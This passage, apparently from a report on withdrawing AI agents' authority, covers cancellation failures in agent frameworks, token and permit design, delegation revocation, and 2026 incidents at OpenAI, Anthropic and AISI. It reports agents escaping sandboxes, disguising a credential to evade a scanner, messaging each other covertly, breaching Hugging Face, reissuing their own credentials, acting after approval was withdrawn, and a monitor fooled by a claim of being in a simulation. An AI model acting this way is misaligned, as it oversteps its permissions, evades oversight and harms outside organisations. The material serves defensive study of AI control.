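Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six open-source frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents. The tests used small programs with no language model, in which a tool recorded the moment it acted. The table shows whether the action still happened after each kind of stop:

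| Framework | During an approval pause | After cancellation | Despite a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first four frameworks, cancellation failed when the tool ran on a worker thread, which keeps running after the framework reports the run cancelled. The same tool stopped cleanly in three of them when written as a coroutine, a function that Python can interrupt. In LangGraph.js, even a coroutine kept running, because JavaScript has no equivalent way to interrupt it. A developer could therefore break cancellation by rewriting a tool, without changing any permission setting.

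The approval pauses failed for a different reason. If a model requests two actions in the same step and only one needs approval, the framework pauses that one and runs the other. A person who then rejects the whole step is too late to stop the action that didn't need approval.

These programs show that the failures can happen, but not how often. For approval pauses, Khan also ran live models in LangGraph on three tasks likely to trigger the problem. An action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, and the rate varied by model, from 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o to none with DeepSeek's chat model. These failures were much rarer on ordinary customer-service tasks, where models mostly sent one action at a time. There is no comparable rate for cancellation, but users have publicly reported failures, including a LlamaIndex task that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed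 out.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release every action with outside effects before the tool performs it. It holds actions that need approval, blocks repeats of any action it has already released in the same run, and blocks everything from a cancelled run. A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but the gate blocks the refund it tries to issue. With SoundGate, no action went through during a pause in the same 1,200 runs, and the gate prevented every cancellation failure in the table. In 20 customer-service episodes, it released all 20 legitimate changes, adding a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

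The gate protects only tools that developers have routed through it. In case they forget one, Khan adds operating-system rules that block network access to anything except the gate, so the forgotten tool fails visibly. SoundGate also tracks cancellation by run, so if the payments worker submits the chandelier refund under its own run, cancelling the agent's run won't stop the refund.

### Four ways to revoke, and what each costs

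The number of calls an agent can still make after a revocation depends on how soon the tool stops accepting its authority:

calls left ≤ calls per second × seconds until the tool stops accepting them

If a token lasts 30 seconds and an agent makes one call a second, the agent can make up to 30 more calls when its access is revoked just after the token is issued. If revocations come at random moments in a token's life, the average is 15. At level 3, 30 refunds of $50 would cost the shop $1,500. Limiting a token's use can reduce this loss with less overhead than shortening its lifetime. AgentCap's money-transfer token also lasts 30 seconds but permits only one call. A daily allowance of $300 would stop the agent after six refunds.

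The shop has three alternatives to waiting for expiry. The tool can ask the issuer at each use whether the token is still valid. The issuer can push a notice to every tool when it revokes a token. Or the shop can fence the tool, which means installing a rule there that refuses anything relying on the old grant. The delays below are illustrative:

| Method | Added delay per call | Residual access | Calls left at one a second |
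|---|---|---|---|
| Let a 30-second token expire | Almost none | Up to 30 seconds | Up to 30 |
| Ask the issuer at each use | 40 milliseconds | Only a call already past the check | At most 1 |
| Push a notice that takes 2 seconds | Almost none | 2 seconds, if the notice arrives | Up to 2 |
| Fence the tool, which takes 1 second | Under 1 millisecond | 1 second | At most 1 |

Checking each call with the token's issuer adds 40 seconds to a task of 1,000 calls and makes the issuer a single point of failure. If the issuer is down, the tool must either refuse legitimate calls or accept unchecked ones. If the tool caches each answer for ten seconds to save time, a revoked agent can keep its access for up to ten more seconds. Push notices avoid the delay, but a lost notice leaves access in place until the token expires, so they work best with short-lived tokens.

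The first three methods act on the agent's token, so none of them would have stopped the worker from completing the chandelier refund with its own credential. A fence can stop the refund if the tool has recorded which grant the reservation came from.

A simple calculation shows how long a token should last when the shop relies on expiry. Let T be the lifetime in seconds, c the cost of renewing a token, λ the number of revocations per second, and h the average loss from each second of stale access. Then

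cost per second = c ÷ T + λ × h × T ÷ 2

which is lowest when T = √(2c ÷ (λh)). If a renewal costs a hundredth of a cent, the shop revokes a token once every 30 days, and stale access loses it $1 a second, the best lifetime is about 23 seconds. If stale access costs 100 times as much, the best lifetime is about 2.3 seconds.

The formula leaves out legitimate work that fails because its permission expires too early. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, measured this with single-use permits, each good for one change to a record. When sixteen workers shared one client program, almost none of the changes finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime, because the median wait inside the program was 342 milliseconds. With a one-second lifetime, nearly 99% finished. In cloud tests where each worker had its own process, more than 95% finished within 100 milliseconds. An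 operator who wants very short permits may therefore need to reduce delays in legitimate work first.

### Why the last check must come with the effect

Checking with the issuer at each use still leaves a gap between the check and the action. Suppose the refund system confirms that the manager's approval stands, the manager withdraws it 20 milliseconds later, and the payment goes through 30 milliseconds after that. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Santos-Grueiro argues that a service should check authority in the same indivisible operation that makes the change permanent, such as the database transaction that records the payment.

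One might hope that the agent would notice the withdrawal and stop. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks involving durable changes to local services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner of the service withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent then received either no signal, a notice, or no notice but a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often it completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service itself did not check:

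| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused to answer some of the requests, so its results come from a selected subset.

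The first column partly reflects the set-up, since without a signal no agent could discover that an approval had been withdrawn. The last column is more informative about the models. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. Notices worked well for the three strongest models when the notices arrived in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

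Those figures mix revocation with other changes, but two smaller experiments test revocation alone. In three retail tasks, an approval was revoked just before the agent's first change to the database. Every model except Qwen still made the change in all three runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave full marks each time. Qwen rarely finished these tasks even with a valid approval.

In the second experiment, agents fixed a bug in a software library and published the result. In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models, the service had silently revoked permission to publish to production but checked only that the code repository was unchanged. The agents published to production in all 12. In another 12 runs with these models, the service also checked the permission as it published, and every attempt to publish to production failed. In 11 of those runs, the agent then followed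 its instructions and published to a test server for which it had separate permission. In the other run, it stopped.

The unauthorised code passed its tests in every case, so a promotion rule that counts completed tasks would have treated those runs as evidence that the agent could be trusted.

A more attentive model wouldn't always help, because some frameworks, including LangChain, don't call the model again before running an action that a person has approved. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the record it concerned before LangChain resumed, and LangChain still ran all 28 actions that were no longer authorized. An added check blocked all 28. OpenClaw, a released agent product, had to fix a similar flaw that let a queued action run after the operator had tightened the policy.

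Checking approval again just before the change isn't enough either. In another test, the software checked the approval service a second time and then wrote to a separate ticket system. This stopped changes whose approval had already been withdrawn, but when approval was withdrawn between the second check and the write, the change went through in all 15 runs.

A service can also check the right facts but combine them wrongly. Suppose a manager approves a refund on the first version of a customer's claim. The customer edits the claim, and the manager approves the second version but then withdraws that approval. The first approval is still live, but it covers a version that has been replaced. If the service checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval names the current version, both checks pass and it pays an unauthorised refund. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate,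 therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition.

When approvals and payments belong to different companies, one database transaction can't cover both. CommitGate instead uses a single-use permit for the exact payment, which the payment service uses up as it pays. This reopens a small window in which a payment can go through after a revocation, because the permit stays valid until it expires. If the permit lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of true time, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the permit is issued. For a one-second permit and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 1.002 seconds.

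In these tests, CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. However, the tests across two services always revoked approval before the permit was issued, so they don't show how the system handles a revocation after that point under load.

### Revocation down a chain of delegated tasks

Delays add up when one agent passes authority to another. Suppose a manager grants authority to the shop's agent, which delegates to the payments worker, which delegates to an agent that checks deliveries. If each program checks with the one above it every ten seconds to see whether its grant is still valid, a revocation by the manager can take 30 seconds to reach the last agent. Expiry times can also leave authority in place too long. If the shop agent's token has 30 seconds left and it gives the worker one that lasts an hour, the worker can act for nearly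 an hour after the shop agent's authority has ended. A delegated token should therefore expire no later than the one it came from.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) avoids the accumulated delay by keeping every grant in one table and checking the whole chain at each action. Each grant specifies its holder, purpose, and permitted data, operations and destinations, and limits further delegation. An agent can narrow the authority it passes on but never add to it. Revoking a grant also revokes everything delegated from it, so a worker that resumes after its parent task has ended can do nothing.

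The researchers cancelled the parent task in five office workflows, then had the worker attempt an action that would have been legitimate just before the cancellation. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five actions, while DelegateGuard denied them. Each check took one or two microseconds. The denials follow directly from DelegateGuard's rule, so the five cases mainly confirm that the software implements it.

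In another test, Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the original grant, as a careless administrator might. This let 30 of 45 attacks through, but revocation still stopped the 15 that relied on withdrawn authority. The workers' own judgement would have been a poor substitute, since two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, including most of those that told them to act after a revocation.

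DelegateGuard's table covers only actions that pass through its monitor. If the worker had already sent the chandelier refund to an outside provider, marking the worker's grant as revoked would not recall the refund.

### A worker that serves two masters

Revoking everything below a grant can also remove too much. Suppose the payments worker handles refunds for the shop's returns department too, and the department has done nothing wrong. Cutting off the worker would stop the department's refunds, but letting it keep its access might allow the chandelier refund to go through using the department's grant.

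Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording, for each piece of work, every combination of grants that would be enough to authorise it and the combination it is using. If either the agent's grant (A) or the department's grant (B) would be enough alone, the record holds the alternatives {A} and {B}. If the work needs both, the record holds the single combination {A, B}.

When the shop revokes A, work already using {B} continues, and work that needs {A, B} has to stop. Work using {A} may continue only if B independently authorises the same operation. In that case, the system has to make a fresh decision and switch the work to B in one indivisible step, without widening what the work can do. Changing the job's label from A to B is not enough. The department's own refunds therefore go ahead, but the chandelier refund can go ahead only if the department's grant covers it.

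Current delegation links don't always show which permissions survive a revocation, so a system may also need old records. Zhu and Wang cite ResidualAuth, a study of what a system must remember to revoke correctly, for this reason. An organization that deletes its delegation history to save space may later be unable to tell whose authority the worker was using.

### Establishing that revoked authority is finished

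After a revocation, the shop needs to know whether the old grant can still cause a payment anywhere. If it can't, the system has reached what Zhu and Wang call "root-scoped quiescence", where the root is the original grant that gives the work its authority. Their protocol has two main steps.

The first is a cut, a single recorded transaction that retires the current version of the grant. After that, nobody can issue or delegate new authority under that version. The transaction also freezes a list of the systems to check and the messages already in transit between them.

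Retiring a version of an agent's permissions doesn't by itself stop work already authorized under it. To stop that work, each tool installs a fence that blocks any later action relying on the retired version. The tool records the fence and the actions it accepts in a single sequence, which shows whether each payment came before or after the fence. Payments accepted before the fence stand, but each needs a receipt. In the chandelier case, a fence at the payment provider before step 6 would have blocked the refund even though the worker's credential was valid.

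The queue can be empty and the worker idle while an order for $450 is still in transit between them. The protocol therefore gives each message an ID and matches it with exactly one result: accepted, refused or expired. Comparing the total numbers of messages sent and received wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

The check has three possible outcomes:

- **Quiescent**: every listed system has installed its fence, and the evidence accounts for all earlier work and messages.
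- **Not quiescent**: the evidence shows something still live, such as an open reservation.
- **Indeterminate**: evidence is missing or contradictory, for instance because a provider doesn't answer.

The second or third outcome never becomes the first, however much time passes. This rule is cautious, but a single provider that never responds can block the certificate permanently. The shop would then have to contain the risk another way, perhaps by suspending its account with that provider.

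Zhu and Wang tested their software on 17 cases. Seven of them concern an action that a worker had already scheduled when the shutdown began:

| Response | Cases | Scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Refused |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and fence, with a process holding out-of-date records | 1 | Refused |

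The action was scheduled before the responses diverged, so the fence accounts for the refusals. The other ten cases include a silent provider, a message in transit, a switch to an independent grant and an attempt to reuse a certificate. Across all the cases, six ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate. The remaining six tested plain cancellation or the refusal of invalid steps and had none of these outcomes.

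All 17 matched the authors' expectations, and a separately written checker rejected 44 doctored records. The tests show that the software follows its rules. But everything ran on one machine with simulated tools, so they don't show whether real payment companies and queues would provide the fences and receipts those rules need.

A valid certificate covers only one grant and the systems on the list. It doesn't cover a payment route missing from the list or a tool that lets some calls bypass its fence. Work under other grants may still be running. The certificate also doesn't show that the task finished properly or that anyone reversed the earlier payments.

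### When the alarm was false

A revocation is harder to reverse than a fall in a trust score. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a retired version of a grant never becomes valid again, so after a false alarm the shop has to issue a new grant and somebody has to resubmit the refunds that the fences blocked. Under an asymmetric rule with a noisy monitor, false alarms create this extra work in addition to the time the agent spends at a lower level.

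Resubmission can cause harm. Suppose the payment provider accepted the chandelier refund just before its fence took effect, but the confirmation never reached the shop. If the shop assumes that the revocation stopped the refund and orders it again, the customer gets $900. SoundGate might not catch this, because it detects duplicates only within one run and the new order would be in another. Before trying again, the shop needs either the provider's receipt or an order identifier that the provider refuses to pay twice.

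As with downgrades, when an alarm is prone to false positives, holding the agent's new payments until a person confirms them is often a better first response than revoking access. The shop then does not have to issue a new grant. The payment system has to enforce the hold, because a pause inside the agent's framework may let other actions through. When the shop has strong evidence that someone has taken over the agent, it should revoke access despite the disruption.

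### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation affects only future uses of authority. A payment that the provider accepted before the fence stays paid, and neither SoundGate nor any similar gate can stop an approved action already on its way to an outside service. The shop can ask the customer to return the $450 or start a dispute, but that is a new transaction and needs its own authority, which should come from someone other than the revoked agent.

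Some effects can't be undone by a later transaction. A customer can't unread an email, and the shop can't retrieve a file that someone outside has copied. The agent may also have passed on what it read to other agents, whose permissions are still valid. To protect information, restrictions have to be in place before the agent reads it. Silverlock's design, for example, removes the agent's outside contact before showing it a protected report. If the shop's agent has already read a supplier's password, revoking its access to the file leaves the password in its context, so the shop has to change the password.

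## How access was withdrawn and restored after the incidents of 2026

Unlike in the chandelier example, where the alarm sounds before the money leaves, the agents in the incidents that AI developers reported in 2026 had often been active for days or months before anyone noticed. Most were in cyber evaluations, tests of hacking ability that developers run with some safeguards switched off. The developers then withdrew access from whole tests and whole models, not from one agent at one authority level. The cases still show how long a downgrade takes in practice and what people accept as grounds for reversing it.

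The cases below come from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). One of them involves a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The dates come mainly from the organisations that ran the agents:

| Case | Act | Detection | Withdrawal | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Undated | During monitored use | Undated | Limited access, several weeks before 20 July |
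| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | From 19 July | Separately for each workload |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 23 July | By 31 August |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 23 July, with the others | By 31 August |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Within about an hour | – |

### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

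OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company first tried it in limited, monitored internal use. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner.

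OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user can let the model continue, and nobody has to issue a new grant.

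Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same behaviour in a replay. The replay also used known failures, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones. One of the misses rated low-severity was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. If the rating was low because the command failed, it understates the risk.

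OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access was restored. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. By the time the GitHub posting was closed, other participants had already seen the model's method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

### Two withdrawals before and after the Hugging Face breach

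OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several earlier warnings:

1. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on a shared server for software packages, and reaching the internet against the rules.
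2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
3. On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

The on-call staff's decision of 27 June was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test probably scan networks often, so an alarm about scanning is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. But pausing a test disrupts little compared with stopping a service that customers use, so weak evidence might have been enough to justify a pause. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked two independent research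 organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the June decision.

The withdrawal of 5 July lasted two days. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the credential that the agents had shared and blocked the weak points it knew about. On 6 July, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses and failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server.

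OpenAI had repaired the route and put persistent agents back into the same kind of test before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the agents were exchanging messages. The responders may have relied on the agents' three failed attempts, but three trials without a failure of the repair are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The agents also kept looking for other routes, so their next attempts weren't repetitions of the first three.

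The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face itself ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

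OpenAI's own discovery of the attack began with an alarm about different activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders started stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, so it had revoked some of the agents' access before OpenAI knew they had it.

Completing the withdrawal took longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Staff reported that all work with the relevant family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the main model involved. It then found another version from the same family in light use, which it shut down on 29 July. Zhu and Wang's certificate of finished revocation could also miss a system, because it covers only those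 on its list.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material left in storage from the earlier incident and used it to regain administrator access. Revoking the original credentials did not prevent this, because the agents could issue themselves new ones.

### Incidents that Anthropic found months later

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By 24 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environments had left the connection open.

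The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress argues that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its search two days after another company's disclosure, which supports this criticism. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

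The test runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so these agents had finished long before Anthropic withdrew any access. A downgrade in July could restrict only later agents. In one incident, a Claude model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's automatic checks removed it after roughly an hour, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it, so even a monitor that caught the problem on the same day could have been too late.

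### Detection time limits how fast a downgrade can be

AISI detected its incident sooner, on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. It contained the incident within roughly one hour of discovery. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), dates the activity from 25 to 28 July and says that the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no known harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but, according to Out-Law, had not explicitly told them what they must not do online.

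The time during which an agent can misuse its access is

exposure = time to detect the problem + time to revoke access

The reported dates allow a rough calculation for three of the cases. For OpenAI, it runs from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the alarm on 19 July:

| Case | Time to detect | Time from detection to first stop | Exposure that instant revocation would have removed |
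|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.5 days | 5.6 hours | 2% |
| Anthropic, earliest April incident | At least 84 days | Under a day | About 1% at most |
| AISI | 2–4 days | About 1 hour | 1–2% |

Halving OpenAI's detection time would have removed 49% of the exposure, about 25 times as much as making revocation instantaneous. The tests of TRAP, which downgraded simulated agents in the same interval as their decline, do not include detection delay. TRAP starts timing when the readiness score falls, but in these incidents the equivalent score stayed high for days or months.

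The calculation treats every hour as equally dangerous, but OpenAI's timeline shows that some were worse than others. Between the alarm on 19 July and the first stop, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. They also took control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account. A faster stop could have prevented much of this, even though it would have cut the total exposure by only 2%.

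The revocation figures also understate how long revocation took, because they measure only the time to the first stop. OpenAI took ten days from the alarm to shut down the last version it found. It is now building tools that let responders halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

Checking each action before it runs catches the problems the check recognises without waiting for somebody to read the records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If it misses something, detection again depends on somebody reading the records later.

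### The evidence for restoring access

Anthropic restored access in stages. It resumed its internal cyber evaluations after installing the classifier, searching recent records for escapes and moving high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes. The search found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had exploited several configuration mistakes inside it.

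For tests at outside organisations, Anthropic asked each partner to commit to several practices:

- cut off internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- before the real test, have the model try to escape under close human supervision and without internet access;
- confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look outside the permitted area when it doesn't;
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed;
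- monitor the test as it runs, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

External evaluations had resumed on these terms by 31 August. Anthropic had also paused some reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks models practise on during training. Most of this training had restarted by then, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review and others pending a better classifier. Nolan (2026) reports that the pause lasted several weeks and that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks.

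In a later assessment, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The auto-mode classifiers used in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning included an argument that the model was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. This result supports Anthropic's choice to withhold the agent's explanations from the auto-mode classifier.

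These tests concern the safeguards more than the agents' conduct. In a simulation of the package incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. But an agent with a failure rate near 30% would not qualify for an upgrade on its record, so the case for running such tests again depends on containment.

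OpenAI also judges each kind of work separately. Before a workload can restart, it must meet requirements for its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. When OpenAI published its report in August, the internal ExploitGym test was still disabled, and lower-risk cyber evaluations were not automatically allowed to resume. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its Auto-review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. It also found that the instructions and software used in its products could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Both findings support adding those safeguards to internal tests, though OpenAI chose the cases and ran the experiments itself.

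Neither company required a run of clean readings before restoring its agents' access, as Bara's cycles and TRAP would. Both restored access after changing the agents' environment and, in the case of the long-horizon model, after retraining it as well. This approach can be reasonable when the environment caused the failure, as it did with Shajari's simulated trading agent. But OpenAI had also fixed the environment before it restored access on 7 July, and agents got around that fix within about a day.

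Asking a model to attack the repaired sandbox before the real test gives better evidence of security than an absence of alarms. It still can't show that the sandbox is secure, because a model that fails at first may succeed after a hundred more attempts. A single evaluation may involve thousands of runs, so Anthropic recommends long testing beforehand.

Restoration also depends on how people handle alarms. In April, before it knew of any incident, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and readmitted those only after they were repaired. Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Lowering a monitor's threshold won't fix this, and the extra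 false alarms could make reviewers quicker to dismiss real ones.

### The limits that US banks put on agents

The incidents also led other companies to reduce what their agents could do. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November, describes changes at several large and mid-sized US banks. No bank had suffered a similar incident, but several set up teams to study how the OpenAI models had bypassed their restrictions. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the number behind each claim varies:

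| Change | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what internal agents can reach and separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it created | Four |
| Giving agents fewer credentials and restricting their activities | Two |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work it can do | One |
| Testing backup processes for when an agent has to stop | One |

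Three sources said that some of these controls already existed and that the banks had since tested, strengthened or extended them. Measures that only one source mentioned may be common or may exist at only one bank.

Limits on time and volume, like a token's expiry, work even if nobody detects a problem. They can still fail if the agent has started other processes or if its next session begins with the same fault. Kill switches are used only after somebody notices a problem, so they reduce only the exposure after that point.

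Banks are also trying to detect when an agent uses a human employee's credentials. Such an agent could keep working after the bank revoked the agent's own access, and the bank's records would show its actions as the employee's.

A month earlier, large US banks had taken the blunter step of blocking outside AI agents from customer accounts. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, some customers had given AI tools their usernames and passwords, and some tools had reportedly tried to do more than the customer had asked. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley began blocking all third-party agents even though it had not seen any rogue agents in its systems.

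Blocking a whole class of agents also cuts off those that were doing what their customers wanted. Some banks reduce this harm by offering a lower level of authority. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can authorise limited access to their information through approved providers. Charles Schwab is developing controlled connections for AI tools that would restrict higher-risk activities such as moving money. These limits depend on the type of connection, so an agent's good record would not by itself lift them.

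### The cost of cutting off a working agent

Stopping an internal agent can interrupt work that a bank has to do every day. According to Reuters, banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Without a backup, shutting down the agent is certain to interrupt that work, so the person who can do it may wait for more proof of an attack while the agent keeps running.

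A backup process can justify stopping an agent on weaker evidence, if the bank weighs expected harm against cost as the shop did for its refunds. Suppose a compromised loan-processing agent would cause another $200,000 of harm before the bank could confirm the problem. If stopping the agent costs $60,000 in delayed loans, the bank should stop it only when the chance of compromise exceeds 30%. If a backup process cuts that cost to $4,000, the threshold falls to 2%.

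In the shop's example, one alarm raised the chance that the agent was unsound to 29% with the best monitor and 3.9% with the noisiest. If the bank's figures were the same, either alarm would justify stopping the agent if the bank had a backup, but neither would if it didn't. A backup would therefore let the bank act hours or days earlier without improving its monitor or kill switch.

But the bank would pay the $4,000 for every false alarm. If the monitor often raises false alarms, the bank may still do better to confirm an alarm first, as long as the agent can't do most of the harm while the bank waits.
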